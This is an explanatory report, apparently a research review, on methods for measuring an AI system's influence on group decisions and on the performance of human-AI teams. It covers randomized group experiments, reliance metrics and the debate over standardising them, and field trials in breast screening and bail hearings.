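| All switches | Members who first disagreed with the AI and then voted its way | 2 of 2 |
| Direct switches | The same, but only if the AI's own message persuaded them | 1 of 2 |
| Comparison with panels that had no AI | Extra panels choosing Q | 30 in 100 |

If influence is measured by final agreement with the AI, the AI gets credit for Cara, who preferred Q all along. Counting switches avoids this, but it doesn't settle who gets credit for Ben, whom Ana persuaded with an argument she got from the AI. Giving Ana all the credit understates the AI's influence, while giving it to the AI assumes that nothing else would have changed Ben's mind, although Cara might have persuaded both colleagues on her own.

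The last row deals with that possibility. A panel that has decided with the AI can't decide afresh without it, so researchers need many panels. Suppose 200 panels start with the same split of opinion, and researchers give an AI to a random 100 of them. If 70 panels with the AI and 40 without it choose Q, the AI has raised the number choosing Q by 30 in 100. This figure includes the AI's influence on people like Ben, whom it reached through a colleague, and excludes panels that would have chosen Q anyway. It doesn't show whether the AI changed the decision of Ana's panel.

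Researchers who make this comparison should treat each panel as one observation. Ben's vote depended on Ana's, so three votes from one panel are weaker evidence than three votes from people who never met.

### Did the AI help groups choose well, or just agree?

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, compared real groups in this way. They recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings of each candidate, two of which nobody else in the group could see. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best option only by combining its members' information.

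The researchers randomly assigned a third of the groups to work without AI. In another third, each member received private messages from an AI, and in the rest, one AI wrote to the whole group. The AI, GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or play devil's advocate. It did not have access to the ratings or the right answer.

| | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
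| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 (33%) | 26 (57%) | 26 (57%) |
| All three chose the same candidate | 23 (50%) | 37 (80%) | 38 (83%) |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The first result is strong evidence of influence, because chance would rarely produce such a large difference between randomly assigned groups. Córdova and colleagues present it as an improvement in accuracy. But they counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and they report changes in unanimity separately, as odds ratios. The counts in the third row, which follow from those ratios, show that the AI made groups much more likely to agree, while the groups that did agree were right about as often as before.

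If a majority vote had been enough, some of the 23 split groups without AI might also have been right, and the AI's advantage could have been smaller. The result would still be useful to an employer whose panels must be unanimous, but an employer whose panels decide by majority vote would need to see the majority decisions.

The researchers also coded all 3,655 messages that participants sent. Groups with the shared AI revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private AIs revealed 1.9, not significantly more than groups without AI, yet they did just as well as groups with the shared AI. Messages expressing agreement rose by almost 60% with either kind of AI. This pattern suggests that the AI worked partly by helping people agree.

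An earlier experiment found that an AI could change a discussion without detectably changing the decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. The AI, GPT-4o, wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

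However, only 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of groups, both with and without the AI, would have chosen the best city if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned.

This task was probably harder, because every member's information favoured the same wrong city. Alsobay and colleagues also counted majority decisions, so the definition of a correct choice differs between the two experiments, as do the AI and the task.

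### Reading the conversation

A record of who spoke to whom, and when, can help explain how an AI influenced a group, including changes in communication that counting votes would not detect. According to the National Academies committee, researchers increasingly measure teamwork from such records, and use the pattern of messages more often than their content. Such records showed that reconnaissance crews with a software teammate volunteered less information. The committee adds that people working with an unforthcoming AI can become less forthcoming themselves over time.

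In Ana's panel, the record would show a message from the AI, then Ana's change of mind, her message to Ben, and Ben's change of mind, but it would not prove that each step caused the next. Researchers can also estimate how much weight each member gives to every other member. If Ana moves 50% of the way towards the AI's view and Ben then moves 60% of the way towards hers, the AI's share of Ben's new view is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (2020) estimates these weights in four-person human teams from the text and timing of their messages and how well each member did.

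Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to estimate influence from the words themselves. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, is how much easier it becomes to predict one speaker's words after reading another's:

Semantic transfer entropy = average of log₂(probability of the words given the whole conversation ÷ probability with the other speaker's messages hidden)

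If the model gives Ana's next word a probability of 1/4 with the AI's messages as input and 1/16 without them, the AI's messages contribute log₂(4) = 2 bits. In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the average was 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the opposite direction.

This method measures influence on what people say, which may differ from influence on what they decide. For example, the measure fell when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean the stories failed to persuade. The method is also designed to isolate direct influence. It hides the AI's messages when predicting Ben's words but keeps Ana's, so it would attribute most of Ben's change of mind to Ana.

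Prediction also does not establish cause. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) warns that transfer entropy alone cannot show that one speaker influenced another, because a hidden factor may affect both. For example, Ana may sound like the AI because they have both just read the same reference letter.

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found a way to reduce this problem. They gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle and a voice assistant that played recorded messages at fixed times. After each message, they checked whether the team started using the assistant's names for things. Because teammates tend to settle on shared words anyway, they compared this with changes in what the team called things the assistant had not just mentioned. The assistant's messages raised the use of its names for the main parts of the puzzle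 by about six percentage points. Teams also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned.

In another experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the work with an interviewer, without the AI. Each time participants spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words that their own AI had used, compared with 2.79 words that the AI of someone in the other group had used. The difference is small, but it shows that an AI can influence a conversation it isn't part of.

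### When the AI is in another window

Conversation records are less useful when each member consults an AI privately. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) reports a pilot in which three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce a research paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. A silent observer sat with each team and logged what the team did with the AI's output.

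The observers logged 33 interactions. Teams accepted the output once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no outcome for the other 27, so the teams could have used anywhere from 18% to 100% of the outputs. Sankaran and Banerjee suggest that people may have made these decisions privately, or that the observers may have been too busy to keep up.

Participants also struggled to follow each other's work. One team received a summary drafted by Claude that was full of unexplained acronyms. Another decided not to use AI to design its experiment. A participant wrote that AI was "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". But the pilot had no teams without AI, so it can't show whether the AI or the deadline caused these difficulties. Nobody independently scored the papers, either. The pilot's main lesson for measurement is that researchers need to record the private AI sessions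 as well as the team's discussion.

### Questions and disruptions

Researchers can also measure team situation awareness, which is how well the members understand the situation. They can, for example, pause the task, question each member separately, and compare the answers with the facts and with each other. If the AI had wrongly told Ana's panel that P lacked a required qualification, the answers would show whether all three members believed it. This method would be less useful if the AI had changed the panel's priorities, because members can know every fact about both candidates and still have been persuaded to give the wrong facts too much weight.

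Another method is to stage a disruption and see how the team responds. The National Academies committee describes a technique for tracking the people and machines in a simulation before, during and after a disruption. Time pressure can serve a similar purpose. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues point out in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that any team should finish a task given unlimited time, but only teams that coordinate and communicate well can finish quickly.

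Researchers could test whether a hiring panel depends on its AI by switching the AI off halfway through or making it state something false. If the discussion stalls, or nobody challenges the false statement, the panel probably depends on the AI. But a panel can depend on an AI that doesn't influence its decision. A panel that uses the AI only to take notes might stall without it, even if the notes had not changed anyone's vote. The committee considered measures of how well teams cope with disruption to be at an early stage, and called for practical ways to measure how AI biases people's decisions.

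Asking members how much the AI influenced them is much easier, but they may not know. In the puzzle experiment, 77% of participants said that the assistant was not part of their team, although the teams had picked up its vocabulary. Alsobay and colleagues asked people whether they had been able to influence their group's decision, and the answers were similar with and without the AI. Researchers can use these answers to learn whether people felt sidelined, but not to measure how much influence they actually had.

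### Varying when, where and how much the AI speaks

Random assignment can test the effect of an AI's persona as well as the effect of its presence. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with three kinds of discussion: one without AI, one with ordinary AI participants, and one with AI participants given personas. Comparing the last two shows whether the personas matter.

Timing is harder to study. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,611 people in which some groups had a bot that added overlooked arguments after two, five and eight minutes, and other groups had no bot. This design can show the bot's overall effect, but not whether its first message mattered more than its last. Researchers would have to randomize the timing to test that, for example by having the bot speak only after two minutes in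 some groups and only after eight in others.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents representing different people agreed on a budget, and agents that spoke later had more influence. The measure of influence was how close the final budget was to the one each person had wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 50/30/20 and the group chose 40/40/20, the score would be 90 out of 100, because 10% of the money went elsewhere. Like agreement, a high score alone does not prove influence, but comparing early and late speakers avoids this problem if the order is random. However, the discussions involved only AI agents, and people may respond differently to the last speaker.

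In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of AI players in groups of 24. The players met in random pairs for 40 rounds. Both players in a pair described the same abstract shape, and they earned more if their descriptions were similar. Compared with an all-human group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike with three AI players, 23% less alike with eight, and 4% more alike with 18.

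Two measures of influence gave different results for the group with eight AI players. The first traced the words in the final descriptions back to the players who had used them early on, and the AI players' share was 61%. A share of 50% would mean that an average AI player and an average person contributed equally. The second measure traced ideas instead of words, and the AI players' share was about 36%. So an average AI player had more influence than an average person on the wording, but less on what the group thought the shape looked like.

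People in groups with more AI players agreed less with the final description, even when the group had converged on it. But Chen and colleagues ran only one session for each number of AI players in this comparison, so any difference between sessions could be due to one unusual group, however many descriptions its members wrote.

An AI can also influence a group before it meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants talked through a policy with an AI before discussing it in groups of three. Others reflected on it without AI or watched an unrelated video. The researchers asked for everyone's opinion before these activities. If they had waited until the groups met, they would have mistaken any effect of the AI for the participants' own starting views.

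### Influence without advice

An AI can influence a decision without recommending anything. It might open a hiring discussion by asking who has published most, when the panel might otherwise have talked about teaching. Its summary might leave out a candidate's poor reference, or it might put that candidate at the top of the shortlist. The panel has no advice to accept or reject in these cases, so counting how often members agree with the AI or switch to its choice would miss the influence.

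A conversation can show that an AI has framed a question for a group, as when the puzzle teams turned their attention to whatever the assistant had just mentioned. But the framing may happen outside the conversation. In the research sprint, participants silently let Claude choose the research question in the first ten minutes. A record of their later discussion could show everyone working on the question without showing that Claude had chosen it.

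Missing information is harder to detect in an ordinary meeting than in a hidden-profile experiment. In the experiment, researchers wrote all the facts, so they can list those that nobody mentioned. In a meeting, a fact that the AI leaves out and nobody else knows will not appear in the transcript.

| Method | Framing the question | Leaving out information | Ordering the options |
|---|---|---|---|
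| Final agreement or switches | No | No | No |
| Conversation records | If the AI's words or topics spread | If researchers have all the facts | Rarely |
| Situation awareness | Rarely | If the questions cover the missing facts | No |
| Staged disruption | Rarely | If the missing fact is revealed later | No |
| Members' reports | If they noticed | If they noticed | If they noticed |
| Random assignment | If researchers vary the question | If researchers vary the information | If researchers vary the order |

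Random assignment can detect all three kinds of influence, but it requires many groups. Suppose panels choose Q 60% of the time when the AI lists Q first and 45% of the time when it lists Q last. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 170 panels for each order, or about 1,020 people in total if each panel has three members. An employer that fills 20 posts a year would need about 17 years to collect the data.

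## Why is there no standard set of measures, and would one help?

An employer that would need 17 years to test its own hiring panels could combine other people's experiments instead, but only if those experiments measured the same thing. Research on human-AI teams has no standard set of measures, and even researchers who agree on what to measure often use different formulas for it.

### One concept, three definitions

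The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, by Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis, shows how far researchers disagree about appropriate reliance. It covers 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, not just by what they said about the AI. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares the person's final decision with the AI's advice. Ten took the appropriateness view, which also considers the person's first decision, and two took the dominance view. Most of the common measures appeared in fewer than half of the studies.

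| Measure | Studies reporting it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final decision | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

At least five of the 13 studies that reported over-reliance did not report under-reliance. If an explanation reduced over-reliance in one of those studies, it may have made people ignore good advice as well as bad. The counts also mean that as few as one study may have reported both over-reliance and RAIR, so there may be little data on how the two compare. Disagreement across the field is probably wider, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

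A researcher who wants to know whether explanations reduce over-reliance on average cannot use studies that reported only RAIR and RSR. RSR also concerns wrong advice, but converting it into traditional over-reliance requires, among other things, the number of cases where the person and the AI independently made the same mistake.

The same problem affects anyone choosing a product. Suppose two suppliers each test a face-recognition system with a guard, and each system is wrong on 20 faces. In each test, the guard makes the same mistake as the system on ten of those faces before seeing its answer, and keeps that answer afterwards. The guard's first answer is right on the other ten.

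| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers the guard gave up for wrong advice | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Over-reliance, traditional view | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |
| Over-reliance, appropriateness view | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |

If A's supplier publishes the traditional figure and B's supplier publishes the other, a manager will see over-reliance of 55% for A and 30% for B. B looks better, although its guard gave in to wrong advice three times as often.

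Agreeing on a formula would not make the studies fully comparable. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies simulated the AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that results from trials of human-AI teams against AI alone may be hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill. The gap between the team and the AI also depends on the choice of task.

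Measures of performance are easier to combine across studies than measures of reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues could pool experiments that used different units. In their newer analysis, however, most results lacked a score for the AI alone. With that score, they could have estimated synergy from those results without a new formula.

### Why researchers measure different things

Researchers from different disciplines brought their own measures. Human factors specialists adapted measures of communication and coordination from work on human teams, while psychologists who studied advice already had a measure called the weight of advice. Researchers also use the same words for different things. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of studies' full texts, points out that a "team" may be one person taking advice, a group of peers with a chatbot, a classroom or a clinical workflow.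 "Trust" may mean how much one person relies on an AI, how much human teammates trust each other, or how much people trust the organisation behind the system.

Researchers' aims differ too. Someone trying to improve performance wants to know the team's score. A safety engineer cares more about how often wrong advice leads to harm, and a company launching a product may mainly want to know whether people will accept it. The company would be pleased that the guard in Team X agrees with the system on 96 faces out of 100, but the engineer would worry about the eight right answers he gave up.

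Questionnaires add to the variety of measures because they are cheap and easy to write. Of the 22 studies, 20 used self-report, most often about confidence. Other studies probably rely on questionnaires even more, since Raees and Papangelis chose only studies that also measured behaviour. Lee (2026) argues in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, because the trust people report is only weakly related to what they do.

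In 2022 the National Academies committee described a "growing proliferation" of ways to measure trust, the quality of explanations, and people's understanding of how an AI works. It called for research into which were reliable and valid. New questionnaires have continued to appear. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed and validated two more, one on how cooperative an AI seems and one on whether people feel they are on a team with it. A new scale may be better than the old ones, but it makes studies harder to compare unless other researchers switch to it.

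Many measures are also specific to one test bed. Nobody can directly compare the number of rings a spacecraft passed with the number of crates a team collected in a combat game. Researchers rarely reuse test beds. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of three projects that studied how people's trust in a machine develops. One used a simulated warehouse, another a first-person shooter, and the third a two-dimensional search-and-rescue game. The results would have been easier to compare if all three had used the same environment.

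### Proposals for common measures

Lee offers a detailed set of formulas for judging whether a team is ready to use an AI, in four groups.

| Group | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened? | Share of cases the team got wrong although the person or the AI was right |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | How much more often they accept right advice than wrong advice |
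| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right decisions that became wrong after advice |
| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Whether skill carries over to new cases or a new version of the AI |

An organisation could calculate many of these measures from a single log. For each case, the log would record the correct answer, the person's first decision, the AI's advice, the final decision and the times, and the person's confidence if available. When correct answers arrive late or cost a lot to obtain, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or using rough signals such as how often people disagree with the AI.

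One of the formulas shows why researchers should test a measure before making it a standard:

Reliance slope = share of right advice that the final decision matches − share of wrong advice that it matches

Lee interprets a higher slope as better calibration, meaning that people's reliance depends more on whether the AI is right. Team X has a slope of about 8 percentage points (98% − 90%) and Team Y has 34 (89% − 55%), and it seems reasonable to rank Team Y higher. But a guard who ignores the system completely could happen to agree with it on 75% of the faces it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. His slope would be 25 points, so he would appear much better calibrated than the guard in Team X even though he never uses the advice. Lee calls the framework "a starting point rather than a finalized standard" and leaves open which measures would work across fields.

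In *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024) propose a standard way to choose measures. Their decision tree selects measures of goals, interaction and the division of work according to whether the person leads, the AI leads, or the two work as partners. Many of these measures, such as the number of questions the AI must ask to reach a given accuracy, suit a person who is teaching an AI. They would be no use for the guard, whose system does not learn from him. Fragiadakis and colleagues had not yet applied their framework in a real setting.

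Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want AI developers to report how well people work with a model as well as what it can do alone. They propose measures along three dimensions:

- the team's results, including quality, speed and consistency
- the effects on the person, including learning, mental effort and sense of control
- how smoothly the two work together, including how well they recover from misunderstandings

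The weight of each measure would depend on the work. When an AI recommends and a person decides, Kulveit and colleagues would give priority to whether people override the recommendations they should. When a person supervises an AI that makes the decisions, they would look at how many errors the person catches and whether the person can keep paying attention.

They suggest starting with software. Participants would fix real problems in publicly available programs, and the researchers would compare people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI working at different times. They would record the problems solved, the quality of the code, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI. Participants would also take a test without AI before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything.

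### Proposals for shared test beds and reports

Verhagen and colleagues would standardise the test environments instead. The warehouse simulation already lets researchers choose whether a robot is 70% or 100% reliable, whether it looks like a person or a machine, and whether it apologises after a mistake. Verhagen and colleagues want modular test beds in which researchers can also replace whole components, such as the task or the team. They also propose study templates with drop-down menus, so that researchers could search for, for example, every virtual-reality study of two people and one machine. They acknowledge that researchers must work out what a common platform needs before anyone builds it.

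The National Academies committee also recommended flexible test beds, ideally with interchangeable data, algorithms and decision-support systems. It wanted developers to use them again after a product's release whenever the software or working conditions changed meaningfully, which isn't possible if researchers abandon a test bed after one paper.

A reporting standard would let researchers choose their own tasks and measures but require them to describe these in the same way. Hughes and Habli propose a checklist of 12 questions about the team, including its goal, who does what, who leads, how members communicate and how long they work together. Their review shows why a standard is needed, as it excluded 111 papers that used the term "human-AI teaming" but gave no further information about the set-up.

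The checklist has no questions about how accurate the AI was, what participants knew about its accuracy, or whether they decided before seeing its advice. Two studies could therefore have the same 12 answers but reliance figures that should not be compared. Hughes and Habli do not claim the list is complete, and they invite others to add to it.

### The standard that has an official user

The US Department of Defense has adopted one standard in this area, but it does not measure shared decisions. *Human readiness levels and Human Views as tools for user-centered design* describes a nine-level scale that helps developers consider users throughout a system's development. The levels correspond to the technology readiness levels that NASA created in the 1970s to track a new technology's progress from basic research to completion.

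The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published the Human Readiness Level (HRL) scale as a standard in 2021. US law later required the Department of Defense to consider adopting the scale and to report the level of every major programme, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). In *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the department announced that it had adopted the scale. Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, expects contractors to follow because their contracts will require it, according to Aerospace America.

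A high level indicates that developers have done the work of fitting a system to its users, but it does not measure the team's accuracy or the AI's influence. HFES's *Proposed Standard* would come closer to doing so, because it concerns testing AI systems together with the people who use them, particularly in high-risk work. A working group has been drafting its initial methods and measures.

| Proposal | What it would standardise | Status |
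|---|---|---|
| Lee | Formulas | A starting point |
| Fragiadakis and colleagues | How to choose measures | Not yet tried in a real setting when published |
| Kulveit and colleagues | What developers report about teams | A proposal, with a first benchmark outlined |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Test beds and study descriptions | Requirements still to be worked out |
| Hughes and Habli | Descriptions of teams | An initial checklist |
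| National Academies | Measures of trust, understanding and explanations | A research goal |
| Human readiness levels | How developers assess readiness for users | Adopted by the US Department of Defense |
| HFES test standard | Methods for testing people and AI together | In development |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in 2023, and the measures spread without a committee promoting them. About half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis already used them. But wide use does not show that the measures work equally well everywhere. Raees and Papangelis found little research on validity across fields, and they suggest giving similar people different tasks to see whether the measures produce similar results.

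### Comparison against fit

A standard would let the manager compare products and let researchers combine small studies. Combining studies matters for a measure like RSR, which may depend on a handful of cases per person. A standard would also stop people from choosing a formula after seeing the results. For example, the supplier of Product A can currently report the same guard's over-reliance as either 55% or 10% and cite a respectable source for either figure.

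On the other hand, a standard measure can force researchers to use an unsuitable experiment. Four of the 22 studies included conditions where people saw the advice immediately, as they do in many jobs. If a standard required RAIR, researchers studying such jobs would have to ask people for a judgement before showing them the advice, a step the job does not include.

Researchers also have to agree on the correct answers. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with and without an AI. People with the AI did significantly better than people alone when their marks were compared with the clinical standard on which the AI had been trained, but the AI gave no measurable benefit when the marks were compared with the consensus of the human scorers.

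The likely explanation is that the AI moved people towards its own standard. This is an improvement for a clinic that wants all its staff to follow that standard, but it may not be for a clinic that follows a different practice. A common formula for accuracy would not resolve this, because the clinics disagree about which answers are right.

A standard may also become outdated. If researchers had settled on one set of formulas in 2023, they might now be using it for work it doesn't fit. Most reliance measures already fit generative AI poorly, and Raees and Papangelis add that real systems may let people adjust or contest the advice. Even when the AI gives a simple verdict, its answer can be right and its explanation wrong, or the reverse, and Morrison and colleagues have extended the appropriateness view to cover these cases.

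### When a measure becomes a target

If buyers or regulators rely on one number, suppliers have a reason to improve that number even if doing so doesn't make the product better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

If the target is low over-reliance, a supplier could display the advice in small grey type so that guards overlook it. A guard who ignores the system has a traditional over-reliance of 50%, compared with Team X's 90%, but the team scores 70 instead of 80. If the target is high agreement, the supplier could make the system sound more certain, and guards might then accept more of its mistakes.

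Synergy would be an especially strange target, because a supplier could improve it by selling a worse AI. In the earlier examples, a selective guard scored 84 with the older system, which scored 80 alone, so the synergy was four points. A guard who always follows the newer system scores 95 and has no synergy. Ranking the systems by synergy would put the older one first, although its team makes 16 mistakes per 100 faces and the newer system's team makes five.

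Questionnaires and trained observers are too slow for a public ranking with hundreds of entries, so developers will want signals they can extract automatically from logs. Kulveit and colleagues see a further risk if developers use such signals to train AI systems to work well with people. They argue that researchers must first check what each signal measures. For example, fewer overrides could mean that the AI has become more accurate, or that people have stopped checking its answers.

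But without a standard, suppliers can also mislead buyers by publishing whichever figure looks best. Requiring them to report measures that are hard to improve together would reduce the danger. For example, showing advice in small grey type might raise RSR, since guards would keep more of their right answers, but it would lower RAIR because they would also miss good advice. It would also help if someone other than the supplier chose the test cases and replaced them regularly.

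### A small common core

As a compromise, every study could report a few common results, and each field could add its own. For studies in which a person receives advice, the common results could be counts instead of a preferred formula. Researchers would record whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong, then report how many cases fell into each of the eight combinations.

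Those eight numbers would be enough to calculate accuracy, over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR and RSR, as well as agreement and switching for yes-or-no questions. The manager comparing Products A and B could work out both versions of over-reliance for each, and researchers could share results without first agreeing on which view of reliance is correct.

This would take little extra work, because 20 of the 22 studies recorded a first decision, the advice and a final decision. Lee's log contains the same information case by case, and Kulveit and colleagues urge researchers to publish such logs. If a log would reveal private information about patients or employees, releasing the eight totals would usually be safer.

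The core should also include the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, where each can do the task. Readers would need to know who the participants were, how accurate the AI really was and what participants had been told about it. Studies could use Hughes and Habli's checklist to describe the team.

Each field could then add measures of what matters to it. A hospital might count missed emergencies separately from false alarms, and a flight crew might record who passed on information without being asked. An employer planning to use an AI for years might test whether staff can still do the work without it. Raees and Papangelis say studies rarely measure this.

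The eight counts would not suit every team. They fit Hughes and Habli's "AI assistant" type much better than a crew that cannot fly without its AI pilot. Studies that record no decision before the AI gives its advice could report how often people were right with and without the AI, separating cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. For groups, or for work with no correct answer, the core might shrink to a clear account of how the researchers judged the results and a comparison between randomly assigned teams.

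A common core of measures would make existing kinds of evidence easier to combine, but it would not change who takes part in the studies. If 20 of every 22 studies still recruited novices, combining them would mostly give a more precise estimate of how novices behave.

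## What have trials in workplaces, clinics and courts found?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were novices. Researchers have also tested AI with radiologists, court officials, product developers and endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera). Two of the five studies in the table are not full field trials, because the researchers staged the task.

| Setting | Who worked with the AI | What the researchers assigned | Compared with | AI alone tested? |
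|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Radiologists | 105,934 women | Two radiologists without AI | No |
| Bail hearings, Wisconsin | Court commissioners | Hearings | Commissioners without the risk score | No, only estimated |
| Product ideas, Procter & Gamble (staged) | Employees | 791 employees | Employees without AI, alone or in pairs | No |
| Advertisements (staged) | Online workers | 2,234 workers | Pairs of people | No |
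| Bowel examinations, Denmark | Endoscopists | 795 patients | Endoscopists without AI | No |

None of the five trials had a group in which the AI worked alone, so none can show directly whether people and AI together achieved synergy.

### Fewer readers and more cancers found

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women to standard or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists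 look for suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
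| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, and they defined "much worse" as a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out a 20% increase, but the reduction could easily be due to chance.

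The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening and less from missing fewer. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Some of the extra cancers were presumably ones that doctors would otherwise have found years later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

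The European panel thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This shows that radiologists found the cancers early, but not that the cancers would have become dangerous. The interval cancers are better evidence on that question. The AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), as one would expect if radiologists had caught some dangerous cancers sooner. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

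MASAI supports the claim of better performance, at least compared with existing practice. In an ordinary public screening programme, radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial gives less information about the AI's influence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. That is about two extra recalls and one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. But the AI both helped radiologists read the mammograms and determined how many radiologists read each one, so we can't tell from the recall rates how often it changed a radiologist's mind, or how often it did so for the worse.

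### Changed decisions and unchanged outcomes

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person must pay cash bail to be released before trial or can sign a signature bond, which requires no payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. The prosecution and defence could also see it.

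The assessment is much simpler than most modern AI. A formula turns the person's age and criminal history into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy and recommends bail or a signature bond.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners who did not see the tool's recommendation still agreed with it in nearly 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the hearings at random, this difference measures the tool's influence. The estimate may be slightly too low, because a commissioner who learned from the scores which facts to look for could have applied the same reasoning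 in hearings without them.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which shows where the decisions changed. These are the results for people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime.

| Decision | With the assessment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
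| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

Commissioners who saw a high score were more likely to set a low bail, but not much more likely to set a high one. Across all scores, 28% of people committed a new crime before their case ended when the commissioner had the assessment, and 27% did when the commissioner did not. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

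They suggest two possible reasons. The first is that the scores did not predict behaviour well. People with high scores for missing court were only a little more likely to miss it than people with low scores. The second is that the bail decision rarely changed what people did. They estimate that it determined whether a person misbehaved for only about 5% of those arrested. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have prevented misconduct by at most 5 people in 100. The tool also did not spare harmless people from jail, though a better one might have.

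The court trial found clear evidence that the tool changed decisions but no evidence that it improved them. An experiment that scored commissioners on how well they predicted new crimes would have missed the second explanation, because a correct prediction would have counted as a success even if no one could act on it.

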